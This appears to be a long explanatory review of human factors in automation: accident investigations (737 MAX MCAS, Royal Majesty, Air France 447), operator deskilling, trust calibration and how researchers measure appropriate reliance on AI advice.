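Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, and assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it immediately with the normal controls and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure. It therefore classed the failure as "major", a lower category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". This classification determined how strict the system's safety requirements would be.

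Boeing tested its assumptions with pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the stabiliser, which gave the pilots one problem with a fairly clear cause. On the real flights, a faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake and triggered warnings that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots faced several alarms at once and had to work out which procedure came first.

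None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, and the NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately allowed for the effect of multiple alerts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, shared the fault because its guidance allowed manufacturers to assume an immediate response. A joint FAA and industry study had warned in 2002 that existing methods of assessing human error were not very satisfactory. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make manufacturers consider every alert a failure could set off, and that it develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots.

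Boeing's assessment assumed that any trained crew would respond promptly and correctly. Even the crew that landed safely went through several activations before finding a solution, which casts serious doubt on that assumption. However, the NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports, and three flights cannot show how often other crews would have coped.

### Whether skill fades

Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose skills they no longer used. Some of the most direct recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. A Polish study published in 2025 measured how well doctors did without this help after they had become used to it.

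One study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the examinations done before their clinics introduced AI software and in 22.4 per cent of those done afterwards. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the fall as a signal that needs further research rather than a demonstrated effect, because studies that compare two periods cannot rule out other changes, such as a different mix of patients.

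A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then dropped to 36.3 per cent without it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, that final rate was not reliably different from the starting rate.

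The Norwegian trial is probably the better guide because it followed the same doctors through planned phases. However, its results for experienced doctors are compatible with either a moderate loss of skill or a small gain, and some less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. The doctors in the trial also kept examining patients themselves while the software was on. A driver or plant operator whose machine does the whole task gets much less practice, so a reassuring result in colonoscopy may not apply to them.

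### Blame without control

People may blame an operator for an accident that the operator lacked the time, means or skill to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Elish's cases include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, where public attention centred on the operators' mistakes.

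The 737 MAX shows how a design process can produce this result without anyone intending it. If a manufacturer's safety assessment assumes that pilots will respond correctly, the design appears safe, and any crew that responds differently appears to have caused the accident. Partial driving automation carries the same risk. A driver who took three seconds to brake in the worked example would bear responsibility for the crash, although many people would have braked no sooner.

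Elish's idea does not excuse every operator. Someone who watches a film in a car that requires constant attention has risked other people's lives. An operator may deserve some of the blame if an attentive, properly trained person in the same position could normally have prevented the harm. Otherwise, adding a steering wheel or an approval button changes who gets blamed without making the system much safer.

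### Making more time

Designers can give operators more time to respond instead of expecting them to be quicker. The simplest way is to slow the machine down. At half the speed, the car in the worked example would need only 20 m to brake, and the driver would have about 7.8 seconds to respond instead of 2.1. That would be enough for most of the drivers in the urgent experiments. However, the journey would take longer, and a car moving at half the speed of the traffic around it creates another hazard.

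A pause interrupts an automated system before its errors accumulate. During the flash crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically stopped trading in the S&P 500 contract for five seconds, and when trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Pauses can also do harm. According to the regulators' report, many firms' trading programs also stopped so that people could assess what was happening. With so many buyers and sellers gone, some shares sold for as little as a cent and others for as much as $100,000. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how likely the system is to be wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

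A safe default state protects people even if the operator never responds. In the simulated car used for *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, the driver could lie back and, in some drives, sleep. When the automation needed to hand over control, it raised the seat, sounded an alarm and gave the driver 30 seconds to respond before the car stopped. Stopping is a good default on a quiet road but a poor one in the fast lane of a motorway, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Designers have to choose a default for each situation, and some situations may have no safe one.

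Earlier warning gives the operator more time without slowing the machine. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and communication between cars about hazards. They consider this more promising than new kinds of alarm, although a warning's design still affects how well people understand it. Researchers often give distracted drivers seven seconds' warning, but Liang and colleagues found evidence that this can be too short, and the times suggested in the studies they reviewed ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. At the speed in the worked example, the car must detect the obstacle from 234 m away to give a seven-second warning.

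Liang and colleagues propose adjusting the warning to the driver and the situation. The car would predict how long the driver needs to take over, then add time to steady the car and avoid the hazard. In the studies they examined, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended warnings left another 6 seconds. Much longer warnings may backfire, because drivers can mistake an early request for a false alarm. The proposal also depends on predicting an individual's response in real time, which still needs testing.

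Every kind of warning depends on the machine detecting a problem. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested two cars with partial driving automation on a closed track, driving them into curves and towards stationary obstacles. They modelled the tests on two real crashes in which the driver had received no prompt to take over. Neither car prompted the driver to take over in any test, although the systems gave other warnings in some.

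Li and colleagues estimated that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds' warning to take over braking and 1.87 seconds to take over steering. They tested only two drivers, both experienced and fully briefed, so ordinary drivers may need more time. A longer warning period would not have helped in cases where the car gave no warning.

To avoid calling people in at the last moment, Norman proposes that drivers keep making high-level decisions, such as where to turn and how fast to go, while the car handles the precise steering and braking. Drivers would then already know what was happening when something went wrong. He offers this as a design principle and did not test it. A driver who chooses the speed may still miss a stopped vehicle ahead.

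An operator can also act before the machine starts. Scharre counts the ability to predict a machine's behaviour as half of effective control, because an operator who knows where it is likely to fail can avoid using it there. A driver who knows that the car may not recognise stopped vehicles can take the wheel before reaching a queue of traffic, and so doesn't have to respond within two seconds.

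## What operators need to know about the machine

Operators need to know a machine's capabilities (what it does well), its limits (the situations in which it tends to fail) and its state (what it is doing now, in which mode and on what information). A driver who takes the wheel before reaching a queue of traffic is using knowledge of the car's limits. A driver who knows that the car fails to detect stopped vehicles may still crash because its steering assistance switched off unnoticed half a minute ago.

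A machine's capabilities and limits usually change slowly, so an operator can learn much about them beforehand from manuals, instructors and simulators, but no course can teach its current state, which can change in a second. *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* makes this distinction for pilots. They don't need to understand the engineering of an autopilot, but they must know where it gets its information, what it controls and what its targets are. This knowledge "merely provides a framework", and the pilot has to find out during the flight what the autopilot is doing.

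### Mental models and situation awareness

A mental model is a person's idea of how something behaves, which helps them explain what it has done and predict what it will do next. Many people think of a thermostat as a tap and turn it up to 30°C to warm a cold room faster. An ordinary thermostat only switches the heating on and off, so the room warms at the same rate and then gets too hot. Because the room does get warm, people have little reason to doubt their mistaken mental model.

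A mental model describes how a machine behaves in general, while situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening now. Mica Endsley, the engineer who later extended Bainbridge's warnings to AI, divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A driver might see brake lights ahead, understand that their own car is not slowing down in response, and project that it will reach the queue in four seconds. A driver can also see the lights without realizing that the car is not slowing down.

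According to slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, mental models direct a person's attention and provide much of their understanding of the situation and their ability to predict what will happen next. An operator with a bad model can mistake a correct reading for an instrument fault.

Some researchers think "situation awareness" explains very little. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that such labels often just restate that somebody missed something. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concept in 2008, partly because researchers can measure awareness separately from performance. They often do this by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking operators what was going on. Investigators can't do that after a fatal accident, so a claim that a crew "lost awareness" needs evidence of what they saw and believed.

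### Mode errors in the cockpit

A mode error happens when someone does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Typing with caps lock on is a harmless example because the capitals appear immediately. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready while the batteries were in automatic mode discovered the error only when a launcher fired.

Airliners became especially prone to mode errors when computers took over much of the flying. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied pilots using the flight management system, which plans a route and can fly the aircraft along it. Pilots can type a whole flight path into a keyboard unit or dial individual targets, such as a speed or an altitude, into a separate panel. The system has many modes, and it makes some mode changes without a command from the pilot at that moment. For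 example, when the aircraft reaches its target altitude, the autopilot switches by itself from climbing to holding level.

Sarter and Woods first collected pilots' reports of problems and watched experienced pilots training to fly aircraft with these systems. Pilots lost track of which target the system was following and were surprised by mode changes they had not commanded. They also had trouble predicting the effects of their own instructions. For instance, changing the cruising speed could interact with descent values already stored on a different page of the display. Some pilots struggled to picture the descent they had programmed.

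Earl Wiener, another researcher on cockpit automation, had summed up such confusion in three questions pilots commonly asked: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" These questions correspond roughly to Endsley's three levels.

Sarter and Woods traced many of the problems to weak feedback and faulty mental models. Information about the system's state was usually available in the cockpit, but pilots had to piece it together from several displays while flying. Many thought of the keyboard unit and the panel as separate systems and "escaped" to the panel when busy, although both controlled the same system. Pilots often got the result they wanted without being able to explain why their input had worked. They also tended to stick to a few familiar methods, so they had little chance to discover errors in their understanding.

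Sarter and Woods found that pilots had more trouble moving between different degrees of automation than switching from automatic to manual flight. Pilots change the degree of automation most often during climbs and descents, when they are busy.

To test pilots' knowledge more directly, Sarter and Woods had 20 experienced pilots fly a simulator scenario built around problems the two researchers had already found. The pilots could operate the system in standard situations, but the scenario exposed gaps in their knowledge and awareness that could affect their performance when a situation was unusual and time was short. Because Sarter and Woods chose events likely to expose such gaps, the experiment cannot show how often the gaps cause trouble on ordinary flights.

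Better training could close some of these gaps. Sarter and Woods observed courses that mostly taught recipes for particular tasks. They recommended also teaching how the whole system fits together, and giving pilots further training after they had started flying the aircraft. They suggested improving pilots' awareness of the current mode through better feedback, which depends on display design.

### The Royal Majesty

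On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot followed a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose about 52 minutes into the voyage. As designed, the receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading.

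Dead reckoning did not account for the wind and current, which gradually pushed the ship to the west. The following night it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles off its route. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The drift averaged only about half a knot over about 33 hours, and the ship was doing about 14 knots on the day it grounded, so the officers were unlikely to feel that anything was wrong.

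The receiver chirped for one second to signal the change. It then showed the letters "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", meaning that it had no valid satellite position, on a screen about three inches high. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat, and the console's display did not change. Whoever installed the equipment could have connected a louder external alarm but had not.

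The autopilot did not detect the change either. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had programmed it to mark its data as invalid whenever it used dead reckoning. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to read that mark, because the designers expected a failed receiver to send blank or frozen positions. The autopilot therefore steered by the estimates as if they were satellite positions.

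The officers relied on an alarm that sounded if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the position the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning. Once the receiver also used dead reckoning, both calculations used the same speed and heading, so they always agreed. The officers' hourly plots on a paper chart were no better as a check, because the plotted positions came from the same receiver.

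The ship could also get its position from Loran-C, an independent system that used radio signals from stations on land. Near Bermuda, Loran-C readings normally differed from the GPS position by up to a mile, so a comparison in the first hour or two might have shown nothing unusual. By the next afternoon the gap must have been many times larger. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking them.

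As the ship approached land, there was growing evidence outside the bridge that it was in the wrong place. The chief officer saw an object on radar where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west, but glare from the setting sun kept him from checking by eye. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He also did nothing when lookouts reported red lights that ships in the lanes do not normally see, and then blue and white water ahead.

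Most obviously, the officers did not know what state the machine was in. They testified that they knew what "DR" and "SOL" meant and had seen them before, but none of them noticed the letters during the voyage. They also seem to have misunderstood the system's limits. The NTSB thought they probably did not realise that their position alarm could miss this kind of failure, and it found that they knew too little about the receiver's dead-reckoning mode. The second officer had learned the system in about three weeks by reading manuals, watching colleagues and using it under supervision, mostly when it was working normally.

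An officer who understood the alarm's blind spot would have had a reason to look for those letters, or to compare the GPS with Loran-C. Training could have taught the officers which readings to check and why, even though it could not have revealed that the cable was loose.

The NTSB criticised the officers for relying too much on the automation and the second officer for ignoring several signs that the ship was off course. It also blamed the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge equipment. The officers had also left the depth alarm at 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of the usual 3. At 3 metres, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

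### Air France 447

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 knew immediately that the autopilot had disconnected, but they never understood the state of the aircraft they now had to fly. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation authority (BEA), reconstructs the accident from the flight recorders. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust then disconnected, and the flight control software switched to a reduced mode without its normal protection against stalling. Two copilots were in the cockpit while the captain rested.

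A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The pilot must lower the nose to recover. The copilot at the controls raised it instead. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and stalled within about a minute. The false airspeed readings that started the emergency lasted 61 seconds at most, but the aircraft stayed in the stall until it hit the sea, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

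The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but no cockpit message identified this as the problem. The messages listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and replaced one another so quickly that they made the situation harder to understand. The pilots noticed that they had lost their airspeed readings, but neither called for the procedure for that failure.

A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and no one mentioned it. Another alarm had already been sounding for most of the time since the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots may not have picked it out. The BEA considered several other explanations. The pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since he said "I have the impression we have speed" and pulled the engines back to idle. He may also have believed that it could not stall, which is roughly true in the normal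 mode but not in the reduced mode it was then in. Guidance bars on his display were also indicating that he should keep the nose up. These explanations are inferred from recordings, because no one on board survived.

The stall warning became misleading once the aircraft slowed enough. It depended on sensors that measured the angle at which the wing met the air, and the software rejected their readings whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which silenced it. The cockpit had no direct display of the angle, which would have shown him what was happening.

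Training could have taught the crew some of what they needed to know. On this type of aircraft, the shaking they probably felt occurs only near a stall, but their courses and some documents had also associated it with excessive speed. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude. Other crews had responded similarly to earlier losses of airspeed information, often doubting the stall warning or not following the procedure, so the problem was not limited to these pilots.

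More training might not have been enough. The BEA found that pilots in simulators usually know what kind of failure is coming, so the exercises cannot reproduce the shock of a real one. It also criticized the assumption that a crew can always steady the aircraft, diagnose the problem and find the right procedure. Once the pilots lost control of the flight path, they no longer had a chance to work out what was wrong.

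Responsibility is still disputed. The BEA does not assign blame, and it lists both the pilots' control inputs and shortcomings in displays, training and the handling of earlier incidents among the causes. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible" (Arab News, *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal (AP, 2026). Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicted the prosecutors' submissions and the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case.

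### How automation affects awareness

Both accidents involved experienced crews, but accidents alone cannot show whether automation makes people less aware of what is happening. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for car journeys under five arrangements, from doing the whole task by hand to leaving it entirely to an expert system, a program that uses rules to recommend or make decisions. Endsley and Kiris then made the program fail.

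After the automation failed, people who had used full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. They had perceived the basic facts about as well but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because the participants had passively watched decisions instead of making them. Similarly, the Royal Majesty's officers copied coordinates onto a chart without asking where the numbers came from. However, the experiment was a simple laboratory task that measured decisions about a route, so it is only limited evidence about what causes a shipwreck.

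Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues analysed 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more of a given stage of the work or takes over later stages. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. More automation clearly improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but it also reduced situation awareness and made performance worse when the automation failed.

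The harm seemed most likely when systems went beyond analysing information and chose what to do. A machine that shows a pilot where other aircraft are heading still leaves the pilot to decide how to avoid them. If it also chooses the turn, the pilot can accept the choice without working out the situation. This suggests that designers should be most cautious about automating the choice of action where failures would be dangerous, although automating less makes everyday performance worse.

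Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning questioned whether it applies to professionals. They tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test the effect.

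The disagreement matters because professional crews have training, colleagues and procedures that participants in a simple experiment lack. These could protect a crew, although they did not protect the crew of the Royal Majesty. The trade-off justifies testing how operators cope with failures before a system goes into use, but the evidence is too limited to predict how large the loss will be in a particular workplace.

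### The limits of systems that learn

The Royal Majesty's equipment was confusing, but its limits followed from engineers' decisions, and an investigator could find them in the design. Engineers do not write down the limits of a machine-learning system in this way, because the system develops its behaviour from training data. Its developers discover many of its failures by testing it, and operators cannot learn from a manual about failures the developers don't know of.

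When people don't know whether someone can do a task, they usually judge by how difficult it is. Someone who can solve a hard equation can almost certainly do simple addition, so we trust them with it. This works less well for learned systems, which may handle a task that people find hard and fail at one they find easy, as even the best current AI models sometimes do. An operator's expectations of other people are then a poor guide to the machine.

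Experience can help operators learn a system's limits, depending on the kind of errors it makes. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people repeatedly decide whether to accept a simulated AI's recommendations. People worked better with the AI when its errors followed a simple, consistent pattern than when the errors depended on many features of the case or occurred in only some cases of the same kind. Two equally accurate systems can therefore differ greatly in how well people can learn their limits. Real systems are likely to be harder to learn, because operators may not be able to see the features that cause an error.

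An operator's knowledge of a machine can also go out of date. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues found that an update that made an AI more accurate could still worsen people's results with it, if the update introduced errors in cases where they had learned to rely on the AI. Sarter and Woods had already seen different software versions cause difficulties for pilots. Operators of learned systems may therefore need to refresh their knowledge of the systems' capabilities and limits almost routinely.

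In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) similarly argues that operators of weapons that continue to learn in use will need new kinds of training to build suitable mental models. Displays that explain part of the AI's reasoning may help, but they also give operators more to interpret and can weaken their control. Puscas notes that most of the available research concerns older, more predictable automation, so these are reasonable expectations more than tested results.

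Operators can still know something useful about a learned system's limits. Developers can report how often it fails on different kinds of cases and under what conditions they tested it, and an organisation can restrict it to those conditions. But operators can't tell from an error rate whether the system will fail in the particular case they have to decide about. A driver can know that a car often misses stationary vehicles without knowing whether it will miss the next one. Lee and See argue in *Trust in automation* that when a machine is too complex to understand completely, people's trust in it guides how far they rely on it.

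## Trust and appropriate reliance

An operator can rely on a machine too much or too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used the term misuse for relying on a machine where it is not good enough, and disuse for rejecting it where it is. Lee and See cite the Royal Majesty as a case of misuse. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automatic controllers and undermined the equipment's potential benefits.

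Parasuraman and Riley blamed disuse largely on false alarms, which become common when designers ignore how rare a fault is. Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a fault, and an alarm catches 99 per cent of faults but also goes off in 2 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks, it will sound correctly 99 times and falsely 1,998 times. Only about one alarm in 21 is real, so operators may well start ignoring the device even though its error rates are low.

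Parasuraman and Riley used the word "abuse" for designers and managers automating tasks without due regard for the people who remain, a practice Bainbridge had also complained about. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so operators are not always to blame when they rely on a machine too much or too little.

### What trust rests on

Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour, and trustworthiness is how well the machine can do what the operator needs. Lee and See separate trust from reliance using a framework by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, a driver who believes that a car's automated steering works well on motorways will tend to trust it there, intend to use it, and switch it on.

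Time, effort and workload can also affect whether people rely on automation. A pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to set it up, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. An overworked operator may rely on a machine without trusting it much, because there is no other way to get everything done.

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three kinds. Performance is what the machine does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how the machine works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that. A driver might trust a lane-keeping system because it has worked for a year, because it follows painted lines and those ahead are clear, or because the manual says it is meant for motorways.

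On a motorway with worn-out markings, the system's record and purpose would still encourage the driver to trust it, but knowing how it works would not. New operators have no record to go on, but in one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with high trust in its purpose.

A good reputation or a human-like appearance can also increase trust in a system without making it more reliable, according to *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a review of 96 studies by Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023).

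### How well trust fits the machine

Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the machine can do. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse. Resolution is how finely trust varies with the machine's capability. An operator who trusts a system almost equally whether it is right 60 or 95 per cent of the time has poor resolution.

Lee and See add specificity, which is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or time. An operator whose trust has high functional specificity might trust an autopilot to hold an altitude but not to manage a descent. When temporal specificity is high, a driver's trust in a car falls when it starts to snow and recovers when the road clears. When it is low, the driver's trust reflects only how the car performs over the long run.

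People can trust one part of a system without trusting the rest. Lee and See report that when an automatic controller in a simulated plant developed a fault, operators lost trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently.

### Trust and self-confidence

Whether operators rely on a machine also depends on the alternative, which is usually doing the work themselves. John Lee and Neville Moray studied this choice in a simulated pasteurisation plant, where participants could run each of two pumps and a heater automatically or by hand. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes one of their experiments, with 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40.

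Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reported four experiments with the plant. In the second, operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. A model that combined these ratings with each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much they used the three controllers. The third experiment produced the same pattern with different faults. In the fourth, operators more often checked the controllers they distrusted.

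Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, expressed the relationship as a formula:

preference for automation = trust − self-confidence

In Gao and Lee's model, operators keep using the automation until their preference for it, which is trust minus self-confidence, falls below −0.27, and they keep manual control until it rises above 0.27. Trust and self-confidence each run roughly from 0 to 1. An operator with self-confidence of 0.6 would therefore leave the automation on when trust fell to 0.4, take over when it fell to 0.3, and not hand control back until it rose above 0.87.

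The threshold explains why the 24 people running a simulated orange juice plant tended to use automatic control for either all or none of a four-minute trial. The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variation in reliance, but Gao and Lee had chosen some of its settings to fit the same data. This fit is therefore better evidence that the model can describe operators' behaviour than that it can predict it.

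Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust, so an operator can judge a machine accurately and still use it too little. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) concludes that people who overestimate their own competence may fail to rely on AI appropriately.

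But higher self-confidence can be justified. In another study that Lee and See describe, a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. The drivers who knew the streets had a better alternative to the aid.

### When an operator should intervene

Lee's experiments concern what operators do. Decision theory offers a rule for what they should do. Let p be the probability that the machine is making an error. C_miss is the extra cost of leaving the machine alone when it is wrong, and C_false is the extra cost of intervening when it is right. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. The operator should therefore intervene when

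p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a needless intervention, the operator should step in whenever the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8 per cent. That includes cases where the machine has a 95 per cent chance of being right.

The alarm in the earlier example is real about 4.7 per cent of the time, just below this threshold, so an operator could reasonably ignore it, and doing so would not count as disuse. But if a miss were 100 times as harmful as a needless intervention, the threshold would be about 1 per cent, and ignoring the same alarm would be a serious mistake. How far an operator should rely on a machine therefore depends on the consequences of errors as well as the machine's accuracy.

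Each cost in the rule is the difference between the outcomes of the right choice and the wrong one. In Gao and Lee's example, automatic control gains 500 points if it works and loses 500 if it fails. Manual control gains 200 points if the automation would have failed and loses 200 if it would have worked. Either mistake leaves the operator 700 points worse off, so the threshold is 50 per cent.

The rule also assumes that intervening fixes the problem. If the operator can correct only half of the machine's errors, intervening saves half as much, and the threshold for intervening at a cost ratio of 20 to 1 is 1 ÷ 11, or 9.1 per cent. Operators who have lost their manual skills should therefore wait for stronger evidence of a fault before taking over, though restoring their skills would be better.

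A designer has to decide early whether a person or a machine should respond to failures. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing whichever has the higher expected value. To compare them, the designer needs each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the benefits of right decisions and the losses from wrong ones, and the probability of a failure.

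Suppose an automatic system misses 1 per cent of failures and responds needlessly in 5 per cent of normal cases, while a person misses 20 per cent of failures and responds needlessly in 1 per cent of normal cases. A miss again counts as 20 units of loss, and a needless response as one.

| Failures per 1,000 cases | Total cost with the machine | Total cost with the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 14 |
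| 100 | 65 | 409 |

The person is the better choice when failures are rare, because the machine's false alarms do more harm than it prevents by catching the few failures that occur. The machine is better once failures exceed about 1 per cent of cases. In practice, the person's miss rate is unlikely to be 20 per cent in both situations, because people become less attentive when failures are rare. A designer who took that figure from a busy simulator session could easily make the wrong choice.

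### Knowing which cases to hand over

Sheridan and Parasuraman's method can assign the whole job to a person or a machine. Resolution is valuable because an operator who can tell which cases the machine handles well may do better than either alone. The following example divides an operator's cases into two equally common types.

| Who decides | Correct in type A | Correct in type B | Correct overall |
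|---|---|---|---|
| The aid, always | 98% | 82% | 90% |
| The operator, always | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| The aid in type A, the operator in type B | 98% | 85% | 91.5% |
| The operator in type A, the aid in type B | 75% | 82% | 78.5% |

An operator who knew only the overall figures would always follow the aid and be right 90 per cent of the time. That operator's trust would be well calibrated on average but would have no resolution. Following the aid only in type A would raise accuracy to 91.5 per cent, preventing 15 errors in every 1,000 cases.

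The improvement is small, and the operator can easily lose it by confusing the two types. An operator who recognises both types equally well has to sort at least 88.5 per cent of cases correctly to match the result of always following the aid. An operator who sorts 80 per cent correctly would be right only 88.9 per cent of the time. Encouraging people to use their own judgement therefore does harm if they have no good way to tell the two types apart.

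People often use the wrong clues to decide whether to trust an AI's answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems that explained their answers. An answer was more likely to be correct if the reasoning in its explanation was coherent and showed an understanding of the question. But the teams relied more on superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations.

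### Measuring appropriate reliance

Reliance is appropriate when people follow a machine where it is right and reject it where it is wrong. Researchers usually measure this by having participants answer a question, showing them an AI's advice and letting them change their answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used some version of this procedure.

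The simplest measures of reliance count how often people's final answers agree with the AI, or how often they switch to its answer after disagreeing. When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice. Someone who first estimates 100, sees an AI estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that such measures describe how much people rely on AI without showing whether they should.

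A more informative method considers only the cases where the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. The table shows an invented participant who answers 100 yes-or-no questions and whose first answers are right 70 times. The AI's advice is right 90 times.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Number | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Reliance unknown |
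| Wrong | Right | Right | 21 | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance |

In 30 cases the participant was wrong and the AI could have helped, and the participant accepted its advice in 21 of them. Researchers call this proportion relative AI reliance, which here is 70 per cent. In 10 cases the participant was right and the AI was wrong, and the participant kept their own answer in 4, a relative self-reliance of 40 per cent. Both measures exclude the 60 cases where the participant and the AI initially agreed because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, these cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI.

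The two proportions show that this participant usually gave way to the AI even when it was wrong, which can't be seen from the overall agreement of 87 out of 100 final answers. But they don't show which strategy works best. The participant got 85 answers right, while someone who accepted every AI suggestion would have got 90 right, despite a relative self-reliance of zero. Researchers still have to consider how often each situation arises and how serious each kind of error is.

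Studies define over-reliance differently. If a person and an AI both give a wrong answer and the person sticks with it, an older definition counts this as over-reliance. A newer definition excludes the case because the advice didn't change the answer. Raees and Papangelis found 10 studies using each definition, so two studies that report the same rate of over-reliance may be describing different behaviour.

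Averages can also hide the situations where people rely on AI badly. The teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* missed only 3.9 per cent of their chances to be corrected by an AI, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started out right. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed correct advice from another AI 64.5 per cent of the time.

It is uncertain how well these figures apply to the workplace. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices as participants and seven used a simulated AI. Outside a laboratory, people seldom commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, and committing first may change how they treat its advice.

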